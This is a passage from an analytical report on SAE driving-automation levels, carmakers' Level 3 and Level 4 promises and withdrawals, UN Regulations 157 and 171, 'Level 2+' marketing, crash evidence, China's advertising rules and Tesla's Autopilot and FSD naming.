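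It is hard to say what would have counted as keeping either promise. Ford gave a level, a year and a type of service, but no city, speed or weather. On an undated page of its website, Ford said the vehicle would operate in "geo-fenced areas", meaning zones with fixed boundaries. Level 4 allows zones of any size, and Ford did not say whether its zone would be a business park or all of Chicago. The BMW plan was even vaguer, because a platform for "level 3 to level 5" covers everything from a car that drives itself in a traffic jam while its owner reads to one that can drive anywhere.

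The partners also wrongly used "driver off" to distinguish Level 5 from Level 4, since under J3016 a Level 4 vehicle can already travel with nobody inside. Ford called a Level 4 vehicle "fully autonomous", although J3016 uses "full" only for Level 5. A reader of the headlines could reasonably have expected a car that would go anywhere.

### What became of the dates

In May 2017, Ford replaced Mark Fields, the chief executive who had made the promise, with Jim Hackett. By August, Hackett was reviewing the plan, according to Meyer (2017) in *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline*. In 2019 he admitted that Ford had overestimated how quickly the technology would progress, and said that the first service would be much more limited than it had originally imagined. In April 2020, Ford postponed the launch to 2022 and blamed the pandemic, according to Motor Authority.

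The software was to come from Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up to which Ford had committed $1 billion in 2017. Volkswagen invested later, and by 2022 the two carmakers each held around 39%, according to *Ford posts loss, takes sharp turn away from automated driving*. In May 2022 Argo began running test cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel, so it was not obviously failing as an engineering company. On 26 October, Ford announced that it would wind Argo down and wrote off $2.7 billion. Volkswagen withdrew because of Ford's decision, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022).

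Ford's executives gave investors their reasons that evening, in the *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). Jim Farley, by then the chief executive, cited an estimate that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4, but said that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". He wanted cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on a modest computer without shortening an electric car's range, and better driving in complicated cities. Even then, he said, a taxi service would need depots, detailed maps and an enormous fleet, plus a second fleet with human drivers for weather that the automated cars could not handle. John Lawler, the finance chief, thought a meaningful business was more than five years away.

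Argo was also short of money. Ford had counted on raising funds for it on the stock market, which had become much harder, and DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems* reports that Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Farley said the biggest factor in the decision to close Argo was his growing confidence in the engineers at Ford and Argo, whom he wanted working on driver assistance. A chief executive closing a business has an obvious reason to give that explanation, and the costs and distant returns are enough to explain the decision.

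The level of automation Ford promised was achievable, since Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix were already carrying the public before 2021. The hard part of Ford's promise was "high-volume", which the SAE levels don't measure.

The company moved its spending to Level 3 and to more capable Level 2 features. It had rejected Level 3 six years earlier because of the handover between car and driver. Doug Field, who ran technology development, now called the handover a problem that "doesn't exist in L4" and a "huge opportunity" to offer customers something unique. Farley timed the new system to arrive with a generation of electric cars due between 2023 and 2025. That date slipped as well, and in January 2026 Field announced Level 3 driving for 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

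BMW's iNEXT went on sale at the end of 2021 as the iX, an electric car with Level 2 driver assistance. BMW first sold a Level 3 feature in March 2024, on a different model and only in Germany.

### Audi's unused system and the rule that came too late

Audi was the first carmaker to build a production car for Level 3. When it unveiled the A8 saloon in July 2017, it said that a feature called Traffic Jam Pilot would drive the car at up to 60 km/h on motorways with a barrier between the carriageways, and that the driver could watch television on the car's screen while it did so. Audi planned to switch the feature on country by country from 2018, as authorities allowed.

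The Audi A8 never got Traffic Jam Pilot. Germany had changed its traffic law in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road, but no authority had technical rules for approving the system itself. In April 2020 Audi announced that it would not add the system, because the model would be near the end of its life by the time such rules existed.

Two months later the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on "automated lane keeping systems", which came into force in January 2021. Most of Europe, Japan and several other countries base their vehicle approvals on these UN rules, though the United States and China do not. The first version allowed a system to drive in almost exactly the conditions Audi had chosen, in a single lane at up to 60 km/h on roads with a central barrier that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

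Regulation 157 also sets out a takeover procedure with the numbers that J3016 leaves open.

1. While the car drives, the system keeps checking that a usable driver is present. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The system must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it demands a takeover.
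2. When the system approaches its limits it issues a *transition demand*, the UN term for a request to intervene. If it can foresee the event, as with a motorway exit, it must give the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand should the driver never respond. If the event is unexpected, or something has failed, it must give the demand as soon as it detects the problem.
3. The system continues to drive. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop. Within four seconds it must intensify the warning and add one that the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
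4. The driver takes over by holding the wheel. A stray hand is not enough, because the system also looks for steering, braking or accelerating, or for evidence that the driver is paying attention.
5. If the driver has not taken over, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes gently in its lane, at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, until the car stands still. After a severe failure it may begin at once.

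If a collision is imminent at any point, the system must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver. J3016 calls the stop in step 5 a failure mitigation strategy and leaves it to the maker's discretion, but the UN made it compulsory.

Ten seconds is well above the average in the takeover studies, but the slowest drivers needed more than 20 seconds. With those drivers, the car would stop in a live lane, which is much less dangerous in a traffic jam than in fast traffic. At higher speeds, the system also has to identify a problem from farther away. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop at the permitted braking rate, so the system must issue the takeover demand for a known exit about 200 metres before it. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres and needs another 163 to stop, so the demand must come more than 500 metres before the exit.

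In June 2022 the UN forum nevertheless raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, both from January 2023. Each country still has to write the changes into its own law. In April 2026 the market-research company S&P Global found that only a few had, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

### The cars that customers could use

| System | On sale | Domain | Price | Outcome |
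|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot (A8) | Never | Divided motorways, up to 60 km/h | None set | Audi dropped it in 2020 |
| Honda Sensing Elite (Legend) | March 2021, Japan, lease only | Jams on expressways, up to about 50 km/h | ¥11 million for the whole car | 100 cars; Honda then ended the model |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (S-Class, EQS) | May 2022, Germany; later California and Nevada | Approved motorways in daylight and good weather, up to 60 km/h and from 2025 up to 95 km/h in Germany | About €6,000 to €7,000 | Mercedes halted it in early 2026 |
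| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (7 Series) | March 2024, Germany | Divided motorways, day or night, up to 60 km/h | €6,000 | BMW dropped it in 2026 |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Never | Up to 60 km/h | None set | Stellantis shelved it in 2025 |

Honda was the first carmaker to supply customers with a Level 3 car. Japan's transport ministry approved the Legend's system in November 2020, and Honda began leasing the car in March 2021. The system took over only when traffic slowed to below about 30 km/h. Honda leased only 100 of the cars, so the release was closer to a public trial than a product launch.

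German authorities gave Mercedes the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021. Mercedes also remained the only carmaker to offer Level 3 in the United States. The German version of its system eventually reached 95 km/h, the highest speed of any of these cars, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle.

BMW was the last of these carmakers to offer a Level 3 car. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* presented the system's ability to work in the dark as its advantage, since no earlier system could do so. The driver could answer emails or watch a film in slow traffic. When a suitable stretch of road ended, the car gave visual and audible signals, and it came to a controlled stop if the driver ignored them.

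In the same announcement, BMW described a Level 2 feature, the Highway Assistant, that let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they kept watching the road. BMW's Level 3 feature let drivers look away, but only at up to 60 km/h. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Jeep and Fiat, presented AutoDrive in February 2025 and had shelved it by August.

Honda's 100 cars is the only firm number among the five programmes. Mercedes and BMW have not disclosed how many customers bought their systems, so the claim that demand was weak comes from companies' own explanations for stopping.

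### Why the makers withdrew

Stellantis, Mercedes and BMW pulled back from Level 3 within about eight months. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved AutoDrive because of its cost, the technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop its system with the facelift of the 7 Series in late April. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, confirmed this in March. BMWBLOG quoted him as saying that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable".

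An industry survey by the consultancy McKinsey put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, according to a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February 2026. That is roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. If a carmaker spent the full amount and kept $5,000 from each sale, it would need 300,000 buyers to recover it. BMW offered its system on some versions of one expensive model in one country. McKinsey's figure is an upper limit, and a system for traffic jams may well cost less, but even at half the cost a carmaker would need 150,000 buyers, far more than BMW could expect from such a limited offering.

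A narrow domain also limits what a buyer gets. A commuter who spent 20 minutes of every working day in motorway traffic moving at less than 60 km/h could use the system for 220 hours over three years, assuming 220 working days a year. A €6,000 option would then cost about €27 per hour of free time, or about €109 if the jams lasted only five minutes a day. Rain and unapproved roads reduce the hours further, and S&P Global reports that the systems regularly switched themselves off. BMW's newer hands-free Level 2 system, by contrast, costs €1,450 in Germany, according to BMWBLOG.

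Carmakers also take on more legal risk at Level 3, because a driver who is allowed to look away is harder to blame for a crash. This probably discouraged them from expanding the conditions in which the system could operate. Allowing it to run at higher speeds would have made it more attractive to buyers, but would also have exposed the carmaker to liability for worse crashes.

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who served on the SAE committee, describes a technical difficulty that would remain even if the costs fell. A Level 3 system has to recognise that it will soon need help, warn the driver, and keep driving until the driver is ready. "That's going football fields down a road, minimum 6 seconds, probably much more," he told Reuters. A system that can do this reliably at motorway speed is close to being able to stop safely by itself, and Smith thinks it would make more sense to offer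 Level 4 in a domain large enough to be useful.

John Krafcik, the former head of Waymo, told Reuters that for the makers and customers who have tried Level 3, "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". He has argued for years against relying on drivers and now sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian, so he is not a neutral source, but the companies that sold the cars agree with him. Their experience is limited evidence about Level 3 at 130 km/h in most weather, because nobody has sold such a system. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better software to make later attempts more viable.

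### The plans that remain

Several companies still plan to offer eyes-off driving. Ford's 2028 system is meant to work on motorways and to appear in affordable electric models instead of luxury cars. Field wants to keep the cost down by using more efficient software and computers instead of many extra sensors. General Motors has also announced eyes-off driving for 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. Honda has plans too, and a Mercedes spokesperson told Reuters that the company would introduce an upgraded system "in a few years". Like the earlier targets, these announcements give a level and an exact or approximate date, though Ford now also specifies the type of road.

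China is moving faster. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars. A Changan model is limited to 50 km/h in traffic jams and a model from BAIC's Arcfox brand to 80 km/h, each on specified roads in one city. Selected companies operate the cars, and the public cannot yet buy them. According to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026), the government has made clear that carmakers are liable for accidents while a Level 3 system is active, and Changan, BYD, SAIC, Li Auto and NIO have begun tests.

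Carscoops reported in July 2026 that Volkswagen, which lost its Level 4 partner when Argo closed, plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027 (*Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*). In October the company received a permit to test on public roads in Hefei. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, cautions that the permit does not allow Volkswagen to sell the cars, and that the company did not say how many it would test or on which roads.

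### Did the scale cause the effort?

One explanation, perhaps too simple, is that the SAE levels led carmakers already at Level 2 to spend billions on Level 3 because it came next. The SAE committee had warned against reading the levels as an order of deployment.

BMW and its partners laid out Levels 3, 4 and 5 as successive stages. The press sometimes treated the levels the same way, as when Carsales described Mercedes as having "reached the Level 3 target" ahead of BMW. BMW also boasted that it would be the first carmaker to offer both a hands-free Level 2 feature and a Level 3 system, which suggests that the level number carried some prestige.

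The clearest case comes from China, where companies have argued openly about whether Level 3 can be skipped. Huawei says it can't, while the carmaker XPENG and the software company DeepRoute want to go directly to Level 4. Zheng Yali of SAE-China, the Chinese engineers' society, sides with Huawei on mass-produced private cars. She argues that Level 3 cars will collect data on rare situations, give lawmakers experience with liability, and get the public used to being driven. These are arguments for moving gradually, which one could make without numbered levels, and Level 2 cars can collect data too. But the scale does seem to have shaped the debate, because asking whether carmakers must pass through Level 3 makes sense only to people who think of the levels as a sequence.

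Other evidence suggests that companies did not plan their products by working through the levels in order. Google was planning its motorway product more than a year before SAE published its levels. Ford deliberately skipped Level 3 in 2016, then returned to it in 2022 after giving up on Level 4. A BMW spokesperson told BMWBLOG that the company felt no "pressure to roll out Level 3 to all regions" because its Level 2 system was attractive enough, and BMW dropped Level 3 when it did not make financial sense.

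The companies also had ordinary reasons to want Level 3. Farley described time as the most valuable commodity in modern life and wanted to give it back to drivers. Lawler expected "annuity-like revenue streams", meaning subscriptions. Rivalry mattered too. Sage and Lienert (2016), in *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*, noted that competitors were already ahead of Ford in driverless cars and ride-sharing, though Fields insisted that "we're not in a race to be first". Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with General Motors, told Reuters that carmakers have only two reasons to offer autonomy: to hold off Waymo or to charge more money.

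The SAE scale seems to have given carmakers a vocabulary for their promises more than it caused the spending. Drivers would pay, at the right price, to be allowed to look away from the road, whatever level the feature was assigned. The levels probably did more harm in the announcements, where "Level 4 by 2021" sounded precise but didn't specify the conditions in which the car would drive itself.

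This judgement rests on press releases, interviews and investor calls, where executives have good reason to talk about customers rather than admit that they were aiming for a particular level. Internal planning papers would be better evidence because they could show whether managers chose "Level 3" first and looked for a use afterwards, but none of these carmakers has published any.

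## "Level 2+" as a marketing category

BMW and Mercedes gave up their Level 3 systems in favour of features that the industry calls "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". J3016 has no such levels and rules out fractional ones. Companies that sell chips, cameras and maps to carmakers introduced the names, and each used them to describe its own products.

### Where the plus came from

Mobileye, the Israeli camera supplier that had promised driverless cars with BMW, says it invented the term "Level 2+". Mobileye's *Understanding L2+ in Five Questions* (2020) credits its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and his team with thinking of the category in 2017 and introducing it at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, in January 2018. That account fits the earliest documented use, in *2018 CES* (2018), a press release from Intel, which then owned Mobileye. The release announced "an entire new category called Level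 2+".

Mobileye's new category depended on a detailed map of lanes, signs and traffic lights, which the company would build from data uploaded by cameras already fitted to ordinary cars. The cameras would upload about 10 kilobytes for every kilometre driven. A car with the map could stay centred in its lane where the markings were faint or missing, as on a sharp slip road or a newly surfaced street.

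Nvidia, the chipmaker, gave the term another meaning a year later. In *Introducing NVIDIA DRIVE AutoPilot*, Shapiro (2019) presented the company's new computer at CES as the world's first "commercially available" Level 2+ system, although production was not due to start until 2020. In *Leveling Up*, published that February, Shapiro (2019) wrote that Level 2+ required sensors all round the car, neural networks to interpret their data, and cockpit services such as driver monitoring and voice control. These features need a lot of computing power, which Nvidia sells. A detailed map was optional, because Nvidia's system could memorise a driver's usual routes without one.

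*'Level 2+'* (2021), an article in SAE International's trade magazine, instead credits the German parts maker ZF with popularising the label. Engineers had said "Level 2-point-something" until the "more market-friendly" plus sign replaced it. ZF used the term for any added safety and comfort features that kept the driver involved, including a camera and radar package priced well below $1,000. The magazine called Level 2+ the dominant trend in driver assistance, although SAE's own standard already ruled out such labels.

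Suppliers do not even agree on whether Level 2+ includes hands-free driving. Mobileye gave hands-free motorway driving as an example of it. Ambarella's *Onward to L2*, a chip supplier's guide to the category, says that there is "no established definition" but that the driver's hands must stay on the wheel, because hands-free driving would be Level 3. That last claim is wrong, since under J3016 a hands-free feature is Level 2 as long as the driver has to watch the road.

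Mobileye did not follow its own definition either. The first Level 2+ car it names, the Nissan Skyline, did not use the map to improve its sensing. In a slide presentation, Mobileye (2020) counted Volkswagen's Travel Assist, which drivers are meant to use with a hand on the wheel, and Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise as Level 2+.

In common usage, according to the enthusiast site BenzInsider, "Level 2 Plus" means hands-free motorway driving with automatic lane changes, and "Level 2 Plus Plus" means that the car can also find its way through a town. Mercedes uses the second label for MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from a parking space to a destination under the driver's supervision. Gizmodo's *Mercedes-Benz Chases After Tesla's FSD With MB.Drive Assist Pro* reports that Mercedes justifies the label differently, arguing that drivers are more alert than in rival systems because they can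 steer along with the car. Accounts of the January 2026 launch disagree on whether drivers may let go of the wheel. electrive's *Mercedes introduces new driving assistant in the US* (2026) says they may, while Digital Today's *Mercedes-Benz unveils MB.Drive Assist Pro city ADAS, CLA prototype test* says they must always hold it.

Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.5", "quasi-L3" and "L2.9" to exaggerate what their cars could do while avoiding legal risk, according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022). China's national classification, which broadly follows SAE's, came into force in March 2022, and CnEVPost expected it to bring some order. Three years later, carmakers were still claiming "Level 2.9 or 2.999", according to Li's *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars* (2025).

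### One level for two very different systems

Level 2 covers a wide range of systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, describes the basic kind as lane centring and adaptive cruise control working at the same time. At the other end of the range, Mobileye's *Product Portfolio 2024* (2024) describes SuperVision, which follows a route through towns and along motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver's hands are free.

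| | Basic lane centring | SuperVision |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Stays in its lane and keeps a gap from the car in front | Follows a route on motorways, rural roads and city streets |
| Driver's hands | Usually on the wheel | Off the wheel |
| Who watches the road and responds | Driver | Driver |
| Who performs the fallback | Driver | Driver |
| Level in J3016 | 2 | 2 |
| Usual trade label | Level 2 | Level 2+ or Level 2++ |

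SuperVision is far more capable, but its driver has the same duties. Those duties change with the next product in Mobileye's catalogue, Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away and can stop safely on the hard shoulder by itself. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification on monitoring drivers, likewise treats both hands-on and hands-free systems as Level 2.

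A carmaker that advertises "Level 2+" suggests that its car is close to Level 3 without accepting any of Level 3's obligations. Suppliers have been fairly open about this. Mobileye described the category as "something in between Level 2 and Level 3" that could offer "pseudo-autonomy". Glen DeVos, technology chief at the parts maker Aptiv, told SAE's magazine that his customers wanted to bring Level 2 systems "right up to the line" while keeping the driver involved, and that they earned a very good margin on them. A buyer may wrongly infer that a system close to Level 3 needs less watching.

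Supervising the more capable system may be harder. A driver whose car stays in its lane mostly has to check that it is slowing for the traffic ahead. In a town, the driver also has to guess whether the car has noticed an oncoming vehicle before it turns across its path. A driver turning by hand would wait for the vehicle to pass, but if a supervising driver brakes once the car has started to turn, it may stop in the other vehicle's path.

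### Forbid the label or define it

The Autopian's *PSA*, a critic's response to Mercedes, argues that people who add pluses are treating a division of responsibility as a score. It compares the label to calling a clever six-year-old "Kid++" when the child may be good at reading and building things but still needs a babysitter. Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, pointed out on Twitter in March 2021 that "L2+" could mean "Level 2 and higher" or "advanced Level 2", and that no central source defines the term (The Next Web, 2021).

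The label's defenders are right that J3016 has no separate term for hands-free Level 2 driving, and that buyers and engineers need some way to distinguish it from ordinary lane centring. But a plus sign does this poorly when one company uses it for a map and another for a computer. The SAE committee's own method of stating the domain along with the level works better. A buyer who reads "Level 2, hands-free on motorways with a central barrier, up to 130 km/h" knows what the car does and who has to watch the road. Such a description is too long for an advertisement, which is probably why carmakers do not use it.

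Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, accepts that J3016 forbids the term "Level 2+" but wants lawmakers to define it anyway. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2024) argues that a definition is needed because Level 2+ cars are already on public roads and hurting people. He would classify a feature as Level 2 if it only drives along a single road, even if it changes lanes, and as Level 2+ if it can also turn at a junction or take a slip road onto another road.

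He argues for a separate category because of automation complacency, which he expects to be worse when the car handles almost everything. He doubts that warnings will keep drivers ready after hours of monotony. The car would therefore have to keep everyone safe for 10 or 30 seconds, and sometimes longer, while the driver returns to the task. That resembles Level 3, so he wants lawmakers to put the new category and Level 3 under the same rules.

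Under Koopman's definition, a hands-free feature that stays on one motorway would be plain Level 2, although it is commonly called Level 2+. A hands-on feature that takes motorway exits would change from Level 2 to Level 2+. This definition is reasonable if the aim is to identify cars that drive well enough to make supervision feel unnecessary, though a hands-free motorway feature could also do that on a long, straight road.

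Cost is a more serious difficulty. ZF's engineers told SAE's magazine that a system which can wait for the driver to take over needs duplicated sensors and controls, and soon approaches the full Level 4 hardware. Carmakers chose Level 2+ to avoid that expense. If lawmakers required Level 2+ systems to drive safely for 30 seconds without help, much of their price advantage over Level 3 would disappear, and perhaps many of the products too. Koopman might think that the right result, since he believes the present arrangement saves money by leaving drivers to take the blame for crashes they were poorly placed to prevent.

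### UN Regulation 171

The United Nations forum that wrote the rules for Level 3 has a separate regulation, Regulation 171, for advanced Level 2 systems, which it calls *driver control assistance systems*. The regulation came into force in September 2024. The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but according to S&P Global, the regulation now allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts by itself. An updated version, which Mercedes's city system complies with, takes effect on 1 January 2027 in the countries that apply UN rules, according to *Mercedes Urban Point-to-Point Driving in Sindelfingen* (Dickmann, 2026).

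In exchange, the car must monitor the driver constantly. If the driver looks away from the road for about five seconds, the car must give a warning and then intensify it. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops. Regulation 157, by contrast, lets a Level 3 driver look away. One of BMW's newer Level 2 features also uses the monitoring to let the driver confirm a lane change with a glance, and the car then changes lanes.

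Carmakers can sell a Level 2+ feature more easily than a Level 3 one because the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver. A system approved under UN Regulation 171 avoids the liability and the country-by-country changes in law that have held back faster Level 3 systems, so carmakers can offer it across many countries and models. S&P Global expects Level 2+ to become the mainstream form of automation between 2026 and 2030, while Level 3 remains a niche. Outside the UN system, the United States never formally prohibited hands-free driving, whereas China prohibits it even at Level 3.

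The regulation's weakness is that cameras can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are following the traffic. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* recommends cameras that track the eyes and detect phone use, but a five-second limit on glances away from the road will catch a driver reading messages and may miss one who is looking ahead while thinking about something else.

### What the crash data can show

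The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024. It tested how well each car detected an inattentive driver, how quickly it escalated its warnings, and what it did when the driver ignored them. It also checked whether the system would work with the driver's seat belt unfastened. Eleven systems earned the lowest rating, "poor", and two were "marginal". Only the Teammate system on the Lexus LS was "acceptable", and none was "good". General Motors' Super Cruise was marginal and Ford's BlueCruise poor, although both are hands-free systems that the industry would label Level 2+. The ratings assess safeguards and do not measure crashes.

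In July 2024 the institute and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of crashes and insurance claims involving Nissan and BMW cars with different driver-assistance packages. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that collision warnings and automatic braking already prevented. The method could miss a small benefit because an insurance claim does not record whether the driver had the system on. The cars were also older models with simpler features than those now sold as Level 2+, so the results are only indirect evidence about a car that drives itself through a town.

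Koopman had reached a similar view in November 2022, writing that there was "no credible evidence" that Level 2 features made cars safer and that they were at best a convenience with no effect on safety. He argued that many of the favourable figures compared new, expensive cars with the average American car, which was about 12 years old, and compared driving on different kinds of road.

Such a comparison can be very misleading. Suppose older cars have ten crashes per million miles on all roads but only four on motorways, where driving is easier. Newer cars with automatic braking have three on motorways, whether or not partial automation is on. A carmaker could truthfully report that its customers had three crashes per million miles with the system on, against ten for the average car. The system would seem to cut crashes by 70%, when the whole difference came from easier roads and automatic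 braking.

Regulators' figures do not settle the matter either. American carmakers have to report certain crashes involving automation to the government, but Koopman notes that they do not have to publish how many miles people drive with it, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. Company claims from China have the same gap. An alliance of carmakers that use Huawei's technology announced in April 2025 that its system had helped 700,000 vehicles avoid 1.7 million possible accidents, or about 2.4 per vehicle. An average driver goes years between crashes, so the figure must include many events that would not have become crashes. It also does not account for accidents that happened because a driver trusted the system.

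### The Xiaomi crash and China's advertising rules

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on. The car detected an obstacle and prompted the driver to take over. Li reported in China Daily that, according to Xiaomi's data, the driver did so immediately. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and caught fire, and all three young people inside died.

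Wang Yun, a teacher who had admired the car, asked Li how any driver could solve such a problem in three seconds. His figure did not come from investigators, but it gives a rough idea of the difficulty. At 116 km/h a car covers about 97 metres in three seconds. In the simulator experiment described earlier, people driving by hand responded in 0.9 seconds and people supervising automation in 2.4. If both then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the driver steering by hand would reach the barrier at about 34 km/h and the one supervising automation at about 100. The calculation ignores steering and any braking by the car itself, so it can't explain this crash, but it shows that a prompt takeover may still come too late.

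China's main rule on advertising Level 2 systems predates the crash by more than a month, though Carz's *Autonomous No More* (2025) and other outlets presented the country's advertising limits as a response to it. The industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, a law firm's summary. The attached official guide, the Chinese government's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, forbids companies to name or advertise a Level 2 system in terms that imply people can use it as automated driving. It also requires the car to detect a driver who has stopped driving and, if warnings fail, to stop safely.

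The crash made the rule urgent, and on 16 April the ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of major carmakers. It told them to follow the notice, test their systems thoroughly, state their limits and avoid exaggerated or false advertising, according to SMM's *MIIT* (2025), which relayed the ministry's statement.

Many reports also said that the ministry had banned particular words. The ministry's news release did not include that list, which comes from a picture of the meeting's minutes that circulated on social media. According to Li, the minutes list "autonomous", "smart driving", "hands-free" and "eyes-free" as terms companies must not use for driver assistance. "Take over" is also on the list, on the grounds that it belongs to Level 3. This reasoning is sound, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to be driving the whole time.

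Companies changed their language quickly, regardless of the list's status. Carz reports that Xiaomi replaced "autonomous driving" with "assisted driving" in its description of the SU7. Two days after the meeting, the supplier Horizon Robotics launched products that it described as "Level 2 driving-assist solutions", with no decimal in the level.

In August 2025 the two regulators published a draft notice on recalls and advertising, open for comment until 15 September, according to IT Home's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments* (2025). The draft, SAMR and MIIT's *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), would stop companies from letting users switch off driver monitoring. If the driver let go of the wheel or fell asleep, the car would have to respond, for example by giving spoken warnings, vibrating the wheel, slowing down, pulling over or disabling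 the driver-assistance feature.

A draft mandatory standard for Level 2 followed in September. Yicai's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* reports that it would let a system drive only while the driver was engaged in the task, and would require the car to record data for accident investigations. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) reports that regulators introduced mandatory standards for both assisted and autonomous driving in mid-2026. It describes the standards as a legally binding line between the two, and says carmakers had blurred that line for years with vague labels such as "Level 2++".

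## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving names

Tesla called its systems "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", while its lawyers told regulators that both were Level 2. The names made the systems sound more capable than Level 2 without a label such as "Level 2+". California ruled in December 2025 that the names were misleading. A month later, Tesla began running taxis in Texas with nobody on board to supervise them, so the company can argue that selling supervised driving led to driverless cars.

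### Ten years of claims

Tesla announced Autopilot in October 2014 and released its automatic steering a year later. The system kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front while the driver supervised. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the name by comparing it to autopilot in aircraft, where the pilot stays responsible while the autopilot flies. This describes aviation fairly, but airlines train their pilots to supervise, and car buyers may well understand the word differently.

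In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, at a safety level substantially greater than a human driver's. The software did not exist yet, but buyers could order "Full Self-Driving Capability" in advance for $3,000, on top of $5,000 for an enhanced version of Autopilot. Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and the company missed that date.

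The hardware claim did not hold up either. In 2019 Tesla introduced a new computer, HW3, and offered it to owners of older cars who had paid for the package. In January 2025 Musk conceded that owners with HW3 would need another replacement. According to *Self-driving & robotaxis*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, he has since told shareholders that a fault in the HW3 chip cuts its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's. About 4 million cars have that chip.

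In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) for city streets. It could attempt a whole trip, including turns and traffic lights. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses autonomous vehicle testing, asked Tesla what the feature was. Tesla's lawyers replied that it was Level 2, and that neither Autopilot nor FSD made a car autonomous. They said the system might fail to recognise or respond to things such as emergency vehicles, roadworks and debris. In December they said they expected the final release to be Level 2 as well.

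From May 2021 at the latest, Tesla's marketing to customers described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department filed formal accusations over this marketing in November 2023. Tesla then renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which keeps the original claim and adds a correction.

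### What assignment by design intent allows

J3016 supported Tesla's lawyers, because the manufacturer assigns the level and Tesla had made the driver responsible for supervising. Suppose two cars with the same software cross a city without a mistake. A passenger would notice no difference between them until something went wrong, but their levels can differ. The first car has a Level 2 feature if its maker requires a driver to supervise, while the second has a Level 4 feature if its maker has designed it to handle every failure in its domain by itself.

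A maker therefore never has to accept more responsibility just because its system drives better. Tesla could improve FSD from needing driver intervention every few miles to needing it every few thousand miles and still keep it at Level 2, even if drivers became less and less attentive.

The standard also supports a counterargument, because a Level 4 prototype keeps its level while a test driver supervises it. Musk had promised for years that customers' cars would one day drive with nobody at the wheel, so one could describe FSD as a Level 4 prototype and its owners as unpaid test drivers. Tesla would reply that it designed the released version for a supervising driver, whatever it hoped to build later. J3016 doesn't settle the argument, because the level depends on what the maker intended, and the main evidence of that comes from the maker.

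### What people infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested whether the name of a driving automation system affects what people think they may do while using it. The IIHS survey reached a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers by telephone in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two names, chosen at random from five Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura used.

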